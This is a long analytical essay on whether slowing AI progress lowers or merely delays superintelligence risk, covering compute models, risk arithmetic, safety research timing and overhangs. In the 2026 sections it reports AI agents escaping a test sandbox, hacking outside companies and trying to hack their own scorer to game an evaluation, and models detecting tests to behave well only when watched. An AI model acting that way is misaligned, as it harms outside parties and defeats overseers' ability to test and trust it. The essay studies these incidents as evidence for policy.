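# Whether slowing AI progress reduces the risk from superintelligence or only postpones it

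## What can slow, and what counts as reducing risk

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several AI companies are trying to. Many of their employees, along with outside researchers, think the attempt could end in catastrophe, either human extinction or a lasting loss of human control over events. One proposed response is a slowdown, meaning any fall in the rate of AI progress. A slowdown would make superintelligence arrive later, but researchers disagree about whether it would also make catastrophe less likely.

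For years, the people most worried about AI did not pursue slowing it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) described colleagues who had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but thought it delusional to try to stop a dangerous one. By 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, were talking about pacing, which means deliberately choosing when to develop AI above a given capability level, without necessarily halting.

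### Compute, data and algorithms

AI progress has three inputs: compute, data and algorithms. Developers train a model by running a learning procedure on specialised chips over a large body of text, images and other data. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Algorithms are the methods used, and better ones achieve the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

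*AI in 2030* (2025), a study that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research institute Epoch AI, argues that of the three, compute sets the pace. The algorithmic advances that mattered most were general methods for using more compute, and some evidence suggests that finding them also takes a lot of compute. Public text, images and video could provide enough data for several more years of growth, and developers increasingly spend compute on generating training data. Epoch AI still calls the role of algorithms a key uncertainty, because capabilities could improve faster than it forecasts if compute is not the bottleneck.

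In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the link between compute and algorithms with two equations. They measure capability, Y, by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with 50% probability.

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute and A is the algorithmic multiplier, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments, and the exponent on A allows for good ideas getting harder to find. Compute therefore matters both for training and for finding better methods. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Since compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that the two growth rates are proportional. On that inference, halving the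 growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

That result depends on an equation for A that leaves out labour. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this omission excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without extra chips. If that prospect is plausible, there is reason to doubt that a chip shortage would slow everything in proportion.

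### From a trend line to a catastrophe

Forecasters who argue from trends first extrapolate the growth of compute and ask whether there will be enough money, chips and electricity to sustain it. They then use compute to estimate scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI capability, because once models start improving at a task, they tend to keep improving as compute grows.

Epoch AI argues that scaling cannot tell us when AI will match a skilled human at every cognitive task, because benchmarks may miss the work that is hardest for AI and some tasks show no trend to extend. Its 2025 example of such a task was proving a substantial new theorem unaided. By the summer of 2026, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI was listing breakthroughs in frontier mathematics among the things AI already did, in a comment on the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Gaps of this kind can evidently close without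 much warning, which makes it hard to predict the year superintelligence will arrive.

Most versions of the argument that AI will go from good benchmark scores to superintelligence rely on AI taking over AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, splits that work into software engineering and "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running. Its 2026 assessment found fast improvement in engineering and less clear evidence on taste. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. It is unclear whether automation is already speeding up progress. Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new and higher trend line, but Epoch AI's independent figures, as of August 2026, showed no recent acceleration. Full automation might only keep the present trend going. Progress could also be held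 back if data runs short, or if skills learned on checkable problems, such as mathematics, don't carry over to messy ones.

The final step, from superintelligence to catastrophe, happens only if safeguards fail and either the systems' goals or behaviour diverge from what their developers intended (misalignment) or people use the systems to do harm. IFP lists several dangers, including models that improve faster than companies' methods of monitoring and controlling them, and a model with harmful tendencies that takes charge of designing its successors. It concedes that these risks are hard to evaluate with existing evidence. A slowdown plainly delays the early steps in this sequence, but people disagree about its effect on the final step.

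### Limits and decisions

Some slowdowns would happen whether or not anyone wanted them. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) examined four possible causes: electric power, chip manufacturing capacity, scarcity of data, and a "latency wall", the limit that unavoidable delays in computation place on training speed. Progress could also slow for lack of money. On current trends, the hardware for the largest training runs of 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors could decide not to fund it. OpenAI's spending projections imply slower growth in compute from about 2028. When Whitfill and colleagues put those projections into their model, the predicted arrival of AI that succeeds at half of month-long tasks moved from 2029 to 2033.

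A deliberate slowdown can take many forms. Grace includes a general reduction in speed, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, and a halt to some category of work until people can be confident it is safe. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares three policies a government might choose. It could trust companies to hold themselves back. It could set checkpoints, at which a developer whose model reaches a dangerous capability must show that the model is under control before making it stronger. Or it could impose a speed limit, a slowly rising ceiling on the compute that goes into any single model.

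Checkpoints are attractive because they delay progress only for as long as the safety problem lasts. But they depend on safety tests, and Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Speed limits have a different weakness. In the equations above, a cap on single training runs limits C but not E, so researchers can keep experimenting, A keeps rising, and effective compute rises with it. A limit on a company's total compute would slow progress more, at least if Whitfill and colleagues are right that better algorithms come from experiments.

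Some measures that sound like slowdowns, such as making companies hold back finished models for longer testing, don't slow the growth of capability. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) distinguishes them from restrictions on inputs or methods, which do. Whether a measure counts as a slowdown also depends on the baseline. Under IFP's preferred version of pacing, companies that crossed a risk threshold would move chips and staff from automated AI research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today, so this would be a slowdown only compared with the even faster progress that would otherwise have occurred.

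A shortage of chips or money can delay superintelligence by as many years as a decision to slow down, but the two affect risk differently. A shortage restricts safety experiments as well as other AI work, whereas a government or company that chooses to slow down can protect or even expand safety work. However, people can quickly reverse a decision and start using the chips they left idle.

### The chance by a date and the chance ever

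Arguments about delay often run together two probabilities: the chance that catastrophe happens by some date, and the chance that it ever happens. Both depend on conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that someone builds superintelligence. If catastrophe, when it comes, comes soon after arrival, then:

risk by a date = chance of arrival by that date × conditional risk

eventual risk = chance that superintelligence ever arrives × conditional risk

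Cumulative risk is the probability that catastrophe happens at any time during a period of development. Eventual risk is cumulative risk over a period with no end date.

Suppose that conditional risk is 20 percent and the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2035 is 60 percent. Risk by 2035 is then 12 percent. If a slowdown cuts the chance of arrival by 2035 to 30 percent, risk by 2035 falls by half, to 6 percent. But if superintelligence is certain to arrive eventually and conditional risk stays at 20 percent, eventual risk is 20 percent with or without the slowdown, and the slowdown has only moved 6 points of risk past 2035.

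The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Arrival by 2035 | Arrival ever | Conditional risk | Risk by 2035 | Eventual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 60% | 100% | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| Slowdown, nothing else changes | 30% | 100% | 20% | 6% | 20% |
| Slowdown, conditional risk falls | 30% | 100% | 15% | 4.5% | 15% |
| Slowdown, conditional risk rises | 30% | 100% | 25% | 7.5% | 25% |
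| Slowdown, 1 chance in 10 that nobody ever builds it | 30% | 90% | 20% | 6% | 18% |

The last column changes only if conditional risk changes, or if the slowdown affects whether anyone ever builds superintelligence. In the case where conditional risk rises, the slowdown makes the world more dangerous overall, but risk by 2035 still drops from 12 percent to 7.5 percent. A forecast of risk by a fixed date could therefore show an improvement even though delay had increased the overall risk.

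Conditional risk may also differ between early and late arrivals. Suppose it is 20 percent for superintelligence that arrives by 2035 and 15 percent for anything later, because people learn something in the meantime. If a slowdown cuts the chance of arrival by 2035 from 60 to 30 percent, eventual risk falls from 18 percent (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 15) to 16.5 percent (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 15). That 1.5-point reduction is a quarter of the reduction in risk by 2035, which falls 6 points, from 12 to 6 percent.

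The same distinction applies to arguments for worrying about fast progress. According to IFP, automated research could add danger by bringing forward risks that would have arisen later anyway, and by reducing human oversight. Bringing a risk forward raises the chance of catastrophe by 2035, but need not raise the eventual chance unless it leaves defenders less time to prepare. Weaker oversight raises conditional risk directly.

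One old objection to slowing down is that it is futile because everyone will just die a few years later. Grace quotes a version from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects weaker and weaker actors to become able to build a world-destroying AI as hardware and methods improve. He writes that restraint by the powerful actors "just delays this time limit – it does not lift it", unless hardware and software progress stops completely everywhere. He therefore takes eventual arrival as nearly certain and conditional risk as high and hard to change. Grace replies that within a couple of years safety research continues, relations between countries change, and public opinion can turn quickly, which are all reasons to expect conditional risk to change. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, likewise rejects the idea that AI carries a "fixed, random probability of disaster". Both replies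 show that the futility objection depends on conditional risk not falling with time, though neither shows that it does fall.

Whether superintelligence will ever arrive is also open to argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conjectured that people will sooner or later obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. Grace expects any delay to AI to be finite, but she also lists valuable technologies that the world barely pursues, such as human cloning. Lowering the chance of arrival is not an achievement in itself, since a nuclear war that ended chip-making would also lower it.

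Disagreement about delay comes down to three positions.

- Delay lets safety research catch up, so that conditional risk is lower by the time superintelligence arrives.
- Delay creates an overhang, a stock of unused chips or untried methods, so that later progress is faster and leaves less time to react.
- Slower arrival leaves more competitors holding advanced AI when it becomes decisive, which makes caution harder to sustain.

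All of these are claims about conditional risk, and they could all be true at once. The disagreement would then be about the relative size of the effects they describe.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, until then a leading advocate of acceleration, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to strengthen its defences against new capabilities.

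A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter had 1,386 signatures by mid-September, up from 1,171 in an early copy. Signatories included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The letter said that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that the world might need "the option to buy time". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

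The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow development, which goes further than the letter does. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thought the narrow wording helped to gather names, since people could sign without agreeing that the moment to intervene had come. The signatories agreed on little. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that the world must coordinate to slow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was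 better than a panicked response to a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026).

The letter went to a government because no company wants to slow down alone. Each might prefer that they all slow together, but a company that slows while its rivals carry on loses ground, possibly to the least careful of them. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted neutral rules and a way to verify that everyone was following them. OpenAI and Anthropic both issued statements in support. IFP reviewed the letter's reasoning and found empirical support for the claim that companies are getting closer to automating AI research. In its judgment, the claims that automation would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response rested on qualitative argument.

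Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous ones, but he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and within hours OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026).

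## Whether delay gives safety research time to catch up

The argument that delay lets safety research catch up has three premises:

1. Safety research takes calendar time, which money and extra staff can only partly replace.
2. Researchers would spend the extra time on safety.
3. What they learn carries over to systems stronger than the ones they studied.

The argument that delay gives safety research time to catch up depends on three assumptions. The first is that the research needs more time, since a company that could finish it in a month by hiring more people would have no use for a delay. The others are that companies would spend the extra year on safety research rather than ordinary product work, and that their findings would still hold for stronger systems. If either of these were false, superintelligence would be just as dangerous when it came.

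A delay helps safety research catch up only if it slows capabilities research more than safety research. If a recession halved the speed of both, safety research would be no further along when superintelligence arrived.

### Research that nobody can hurry

Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) is an early argument that safety research depends on calendar time. FAI is short for Friendly AI, his name for a superintelligence whose goals are good for people. He expected a race between Friendly AI and unfriendly AI to determine the future, and thought slower economic growth would help Friendly AI win.

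Yudkowsky's reason was that some research is serial, with each result depending on the one before, and some is parallel, with many teams working on separate pieces at once. He thought Friendly AI would need more mathematics and more insight than unfriendly AI. If people failed to build it, the most likely cause would be the long chain of results needed for a theory of stable self-improvement, which would let an AI rewrite itself without losing its goals. Developers of unfriendly AI could more easily cobble something together from many pieces, and they would probably gain more from raw computing power. Economic growth pays for more researchers and computers on both sides, but developers of unfriendly AI make better use of them. Yudkowsky said he would rather live in a world where time ran out in 2055 than in 2035.

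Slower economic growth can give safety research time to catch up if safety work has to be done in sequence while capabilities work can be divided among teams. Suppose safety requires 15 discoveries, each of which takes a year and depends on the last. That work takes 15 years however many teams there are. Suppose capabilities require 300 team-years of work, which 20 teams would also finish in 15 years. A richer world with 30 teams would finish the capabilities work in ten years, five years before the safety work, while a poorer world with 15 teams would finish it in 20 years, five years after the safety work.

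A reply from the same month, *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, accepts Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argues that growth has the opposite effect. Unless the population also grows, a richer economy has the same number of people, each getting more done, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have done side by side. In the example, if growth makes everyone 50 percent more productive, each discovery takes eight months instead of twelve, and the two sides still tie, both finishing in ten years.

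Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments under Yudkowsky's post that the argument depended on many claims all being true, and he put the probability of that at less than 1 percent. Yudkowsky answered that almost anything, even a moon landing, looks improbable if you break it into enough steps. He put the odds that safety research is harder to divide up at between two to one and four to one, and admitted that this claim was the weakest part of his case. By the end of the exchange he was questioning his conclusion but had not given it up.

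Yudkowsky's argument that delay helps safety research is easier to make for a deliberate AI slowdown than for a weak economy, because safety researchers can continue at full speed while capability researchers wait. But the argument rests on the premise that safety research depends on a long chain of insights, which is truer of theory than of experiments. A company with enough models and chips can run many safety experiments at once.

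Some preparations take years for more ordinary reasons. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing AI, gives the example of information security, which a company may need years to build. The essay also says that nobody can predict when breakthroughs will come in alignment, the science of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and that even decades might not be enough.

### Why a short delay could still matter

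Grace suspected that people who think about AI risk have a bad habit of treating every force as either zero or unlimited, so they count a temporary delay as no delay at all. This could make a delay of a few years seem pointless when safety research might take decades. She had no strong view on whether anyone should slow AI down, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

Safety research has to reach whoever builds the dangerous system, and that may be a rival. Grace explores this with a simple model in which two developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities. One of them builds advanced AI first, and each benefits from part of the other's safety work. In one version, a careful developer faces a rival who spends nothing on safety. If the careful developer puts all its effort into safety, it has no chance of building advanced AI first, but half the value of its safety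 work passes to the rival. In the model, unaligned AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future.

In the model, the careful developer does better by going as slowly as possible, though many people would expect it to race. Going slowly gets the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more than the careful developer's own chance of winning. Grace has a low opinion of the model and says the answer changes with the numbers. The result also depends on the rival using other people's research.

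One objection Grace collected is that safety research may go best just before somebody builds the dangerous system. The right plan might then be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, stop, and do the safety work there. If earlier work is nearly useless, an early delay may do no harm, but it would achieve little.

### Learning from capable models

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) argues against any pause. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, notes that people almost never get a complex system right on the first try. Engineers fix bugs in software and design flaws in cars by evaluating how they behave, choosing a correction and trying again, and she thinks safety researchers have to work the same way. A pause would have left them testing their ideas on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, or on something weaker. In her view, developers could already align GPT-4 pretty well, so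 researchers would have learned little in the extra time.

This is the most serious objection to the catch-up argument, because people can agree that safety matters and that researchers would use the time, yet still think it would not help them much. Belrose also thinks a pause would make a sudden jump in capability more likely and would push research underground or into countries with looser rules. She later clarified that she would oppose even an enforceable global pause, because the institutions it needed would make permanent global tyranny too likely.

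The more researchers still had to learn from GPT-4, the weaker the feedback argument is. A developer can train a model to behave acceptably without knowing why it behaves as it does, and researchers could have used a pause to find out. The argument also doesn't apply to the kind of theory Yudkowsky had in mind, because a mathematician doesn't need a stronger model to study how AI could improve itself. Belrose and Yudkowsky disagree about delay largely because they disagree about what safety research consists of.

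The strength of the objection also depends on when the pause happens. Stopping in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, but stopping in 2026 would leave them with much more capable systems.

### Amodei's extra year or two

By 2026 Amodei was using Belrose's premise to argue for a slowdown. He compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models couldn't act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers had little dangerous behaviour to examine. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He therefore thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would be worth much more now than three years ago.

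The attack on Hugging Face and a sharp acceleration in AI progress changed his mind about the pace. He dates the acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI helping to build its successors. As of August, Epoch AI's figures had not shown an acceleration.

According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, a slower pace would let companies put more of their resources into alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), testing and what Amodei calls operational excellence. He wants each company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own and had begun working with such evaluators by November. Evaluators can report whether a company follows its safety practices, but a company could follow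 them all and still spend most of the extra time on products.

Amodei would let companies keep training models but make them take long enough to align and safeguard each one. In his November follow-up, he still describes stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. A pause that every country joined would remove his worry about authoritarian states, but not his other two reasons.

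Pacing also fits Belrose's view of safety research better than a halt does, because companies would keep producing stronger models and researchers would keep getting the feedback Belrose thinks they need. But the comparison of current models to a gold mine weakens the case against a halt. If current models hold an almost endless supply of insight, researchers could study them for a year or two without running out, even if nobody trained anything stronger.

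### Whether a year or two is enough

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, believes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). He doesn't expect anyone to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence in the next year or two, even after accounting for AI companies' plans, which he calls "nebulous", to speed up safety research with AI. The US lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks is needed, so a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement.

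Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how far the risk should fall. Amodei says that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A fall from 20 percent to 10 percent would fit that description, but Lifland wants the risk to be very low. However, Amodei also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland objects that Amodei seems to expect this without much help from other countries.

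AI could also change how much research gets done in a year. According to the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, automating alignment research is important because human researchers are too scarce and too slow, but the AI systems that replace them will still need time. Suppose AI makes safety researchers ten times as fast. If it speeds up capability researchers equally, dangerous systems arrive ten times sooner and safety gains nothing. A delay that applied only to capabilities would then be worth much more than it is today, because each extra month would allow as much safety work as ten months do now.

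The same essay argues that at every stage of development, developers need enough time to make sure the systems they build next won't destroy humanity. Findings from today's models therefore only have to hold for the next generation, which researchers can then study in turn, rather than for superintelligence. This makes it easier to believe that findings will carry over, provided that each generation is only a little stronger than the last. It also favours slow progress over a long halt followed by a large jump.

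One of Amodei's legislative proposals would selectively delay capability work. When a company developed a model with significantly greater capabilities, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. As Lifland quotes it, the rule covers only work on capabilities, so safety researchers could use the new model immediately.

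Lifland estimates, though, that the rule would delay AI progress by much less than a year. He assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. His median forecast is that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are very uncertain. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait.

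### What current models have taught researchers

The attack on Hugging Face is an example of the insight Amodei has in mind. As Amodei describes it, a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and they tried to hack the system that scored their performance. Similar but less severe incidents happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

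Nobody could have observed this in models too weak to carry out a cyberattack. The incident therefore supports the claim that stronger models raise safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of safety research lowers later danger. It supports the claim only partly, because it concerns finding problems, and correcting a problem might take years even if researchers find it quickly.

The incident is weaker evidence about whether safety research on current systems will carry over to later ones. Amodei warns that within six to twelve months a swarm with similar misalignment and greater capabilities might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He assumes that stronger agents could go wrong in much the same way as these did. If they do, a fix for the present misbehaviour has a fair chance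 of working on later systems, but if they fail in new ways, researchers will have to start again with each generation.

Developers also report that newer models recognise tests more often and are harder to monitor. A model that recognises a test, as Astra often could, may behave well only during the test, so researchers learn less from a good result. Safety research could therefore become less productive as models improve, even though there is more to learn from stronger models.

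Safety findings from weaker models can also fail to carry over to stronger models that recognize when they are being tested. Suppose a training method makes a model behave well, and the model is too weak to know when researchers are testing it. The researchers can reasonably conclude that the method works. The same method may teach a stronger model to behave well only during tests, and the test results would look just as good.

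None of this directly measures how productive safety research is. Researchers could test that by giving similar teams equal time, some with a weaker model and others with a stronger one, and then checking whose methods still work on a model stronger than both.

### Crunch time and when to slow down

One reply to Belrose is that her argument supports delaying AI progress late rather than early. If researchers learn most from the strongest models, the total time before superintelligence matters less than crunch time, which is the time available for safety work after near-dangerous systems exist and before anyone deploys dangerous ones. The world should then save its slowdown for that period. Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to wait, because on his view a year of theoretical work is about equally useful whenever it happens.

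The table compares these views in units of safety progress, using invented numbers. Researchers have five years with weak models, then six months of crunch time with near-dangerous ones. A one-year pause can come early, while models are weak, or late, during crunch time. In one column, progress speeds up after an early pause and cuts crunch time to three months.

| Safety progress per year | No pause | Early pause | Early pause, shorter crunch time | Late pause |
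|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with weak models, 1 with near-dangerous models | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6.5 |
| 1 with weak models, 4 with near-dangerous models | 7 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| 0 with weak models, 4 with near-dangerous models | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

If the strength of the models makes no difference, both pauses add one unit. If near-dangerous models are four times as informative, the late pause adds four units and the early pause adds one. If weak models teach nothing, an early pause achieves nothing, and it does harm when it shortens crunch time. An early pause raises total safety progress only when

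length of pause × early rate > crunch time lost × late rate

With rates of 1 and 4, a one-year pause that costs three months of crunch time exactly breaks even.

In the table, a late pause is never worse than an early one, but this assumes that people manage to carry it out. They would have to recognise when models were close to dangerous, which is harder if the models can tell when they are being tested. They would also have to stop when continuing looked most profitable. If the rates are 1 and 4 and an early pause does not affect crunch time, planning for a late pause is better only if the chance of achieving it is above one in four. If the two rates are equal, any doubt about achieving a late pause favours pausing early.

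Waiting is also risky because near-dangerous systems can do damage while researchers study them. If AI is automating AI research by then, the time between near-dangerous and dangerous systems may be very short unless somebody deliberately extends it.

Amodei's dates imply that crunch time has more or less begun. If a misaligned swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months of September 2026, a plan to gain a year or two has to start almost at once. Lifland also wants to start at once, because he expects safety research to take a long time. He would pause AI research and development to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

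## Whether a slowdown makes later progress faster

During a pause on training new AI models, factories might keep making chips and researchers might keep thinking of better methods. When the pause ended, developers could use everything that had built up, and AI might improve in months as much as it otherwise would have in years. People who study AI call such a stock of unused resources an overhang. A hardware overhang is available computing power well beyond what current AI development uses. An algorithmic overhang is a set of known or easily found methods that nobody has yet applied at full scale.

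If an overhang speeds up later progress, a slowdown could shorten crunch time, when safety researchers may learn the most. Some people have concluded that it would be safer to build advanced AI soon, before more chips pile up.

### How the argument developed

The overhang argument began as a prediction about what would happen if AI software proved very hard to write. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a common forecast that computers more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within several decades and that the software would follow within another two, so human-level AI would exist before 2060. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) explains why they doubted that the software would follow so quickly. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown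 twentyfold, without a comparable improvement in machine intelligence. Sandberg suspected that progress in AI depended on rare insights, which 10,000 people working for a year would be no more likely to find than 1,000 people working for ten.

Sandberg argued that if hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will run on the largest computer its builders can afford. They will have little capacity left for extra copies, so AI can improve only about as fast as hardware does. If software is the obstacle, chips will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they find them, a human-level AI will need only a fraction of the available hardware, so its builders can immediately run many copies or run it very fast. He concluded that AI could arrive early and develop smoothly, or arrive late and develop abruptly, but that it was hard to argue for "a late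 but smooth singularity".

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, soon took up the idea. He predicted that the first AI would probably run on a computer "several orders of magnitude [factors of ten] faster than needed for human level intelligence", according to *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011). *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) adds that such AIs could copy themselves across the spare hardware until they outnumbered people.

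Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a general formula, which *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, summarises:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Recalcitrance could be very low if a project only had to buy more chips, if its AI could learn from a vast amount of text it had not yet read, or if everything was ready except for a single insight.

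Bostrom used the overhang argument against faster progress in hardware. As *Superintelligence 27* summarises his reasoning, more hardware would give people less opportunity to respond during the transition, make it harder to limit how much computing power an AI could access, and help small projects, which may be less careful, compete. A fast transition would also make a single actor more likely to end up in control, which he counted in its favour, but he thought more hardware was bad on balance.

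By 2023 OpenAI was using the argument to defend developing AI quickly. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it would be safest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, to arrive soon (short timelines) and for more powerful successors to follow slowly (a slow takeoff). Short timelines seemed to make coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely, "due to less of a compute overhang".

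This reasoning assumes that the supply of chips grows regardless of what AI companies do. That assumption was sensible in 2010, when AI accounted for little of the demand for chips, but it fits OpenAI's conduct badly. In *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, Lovely points to Altman's efforts to expand the world's supply of chips, and Lovely later noted that OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. If a large supply of chips makes takeoff faster, someone who wants a slow takeoff should not pay for more chips. But Altman's inconsistency doesn't make the argument wrong, and a pause could still leave developers with hardware they weren't allowed to use.

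### What builds up during a slowdown

The size and type of an overhang depend on which input to AI progress slows down. Capping the size of training runs without limiting chip production leaves the largest overhang. According to the Second Thoughts newsletter article *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, capacity would grow about 35-fold during a three-year cap.

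Methods would also improve during the cap, because researchers could run many experiments without exceeding it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. Over three years, that would be a 27-fold gain in efficiency. If the largest possible training run also grew in line with total computing capacity, a developer could start a run at the end of the cap with about 950 times the effective compute of the largest run at the beginning. Without the cap, effective compute would have grown by the same amount, but it would have done so gradually over the three years, and researchers could have studied new models along the way.

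The figure of 950 is close to a worst case, because it assumes that the cap reduces neither chip orders nor research. The chips would also be unlikely to stand idle during a cap on training, because companies would use most of them to run existing models for customers. Second Thoughts reports that by the second quarter of 2026 demand for AI computing had outgrown supply, largely because people were running AI agents for minutes or hours at a time, and that rental prices for four-year-old chips were rising. To exploit the overhang after the cap, companies would have to take chips away from customers. They could do this quickly but would lose revenue.

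When progress in algorithms slows instead, as in Shulman and Sandberg's scenario, there are more chips available by the time a discovery is made. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* doubted that this would leave much of a surplus. If hardware is cheap and useful, developers will already be using a lot of it before their AI reaches human level, and the AI will already have read most of the internet while learning to read. Recent AI development supports this view, since companies have trained their models on vast quantities of text and bought almost every advanced chip they could get. If researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, progress in algorithms is also less likely to stall while compute keeps growing.

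The commenter's objection is much less reassuring if training is capped. Developers normally use up surplus hardware because they want better models, but a cap forbids this, so it could produce the kind of surplus that competition would otherwise prevent.

A chip shortage leaves no spare hardware. It may leave ideas untested at scale, which developers could try quickly once they had more chips. But a shortage also limits the experiments that lead to new ideas, and compute would return gradually because new factories take years to build. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, says the overhang argument clearly doesn't apply to slowdowns caused by more expensive compute or slower spread of ideas.

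A shortage of compute could still make researchers look harder for efficient methods. Researchers who expect to have twice as much compute next year have little reason to redesign a wasteful system, but they would have a strong reason if they were never going to get more. The new design might work even better on a large computer. AI Impacts is sceptical, because companies already have a strong incentive to improve their algorithms, and staff who specialise in larger training runs may not be good at inventing new methods. Some improvements also show their value only at large scale.

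Chinese AI companies offer some evidence, since American export controls limit their access to chips. The popular story that scarcity has forced them to become more efficient than their American rivals is exaggerated, according to Second Thoughts, because American companies have also been cutting the cost of a given level of capability, by about a factor of ten each year. This suggests that companies look for efficiency whether or not they are short of chips. The Chinese case is weak evidence about a cap, though, because Chinese companies could learn from American models that were still improving.

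### Two models of what follows a pause

Suppose AI improves by the same amount each year and, without a pause, will reach a dangerous level, X, at year 6. If a pause lasts from year 2 to year 5, AI will still be four years' worth of ordinary progress away from X when the pause ends.

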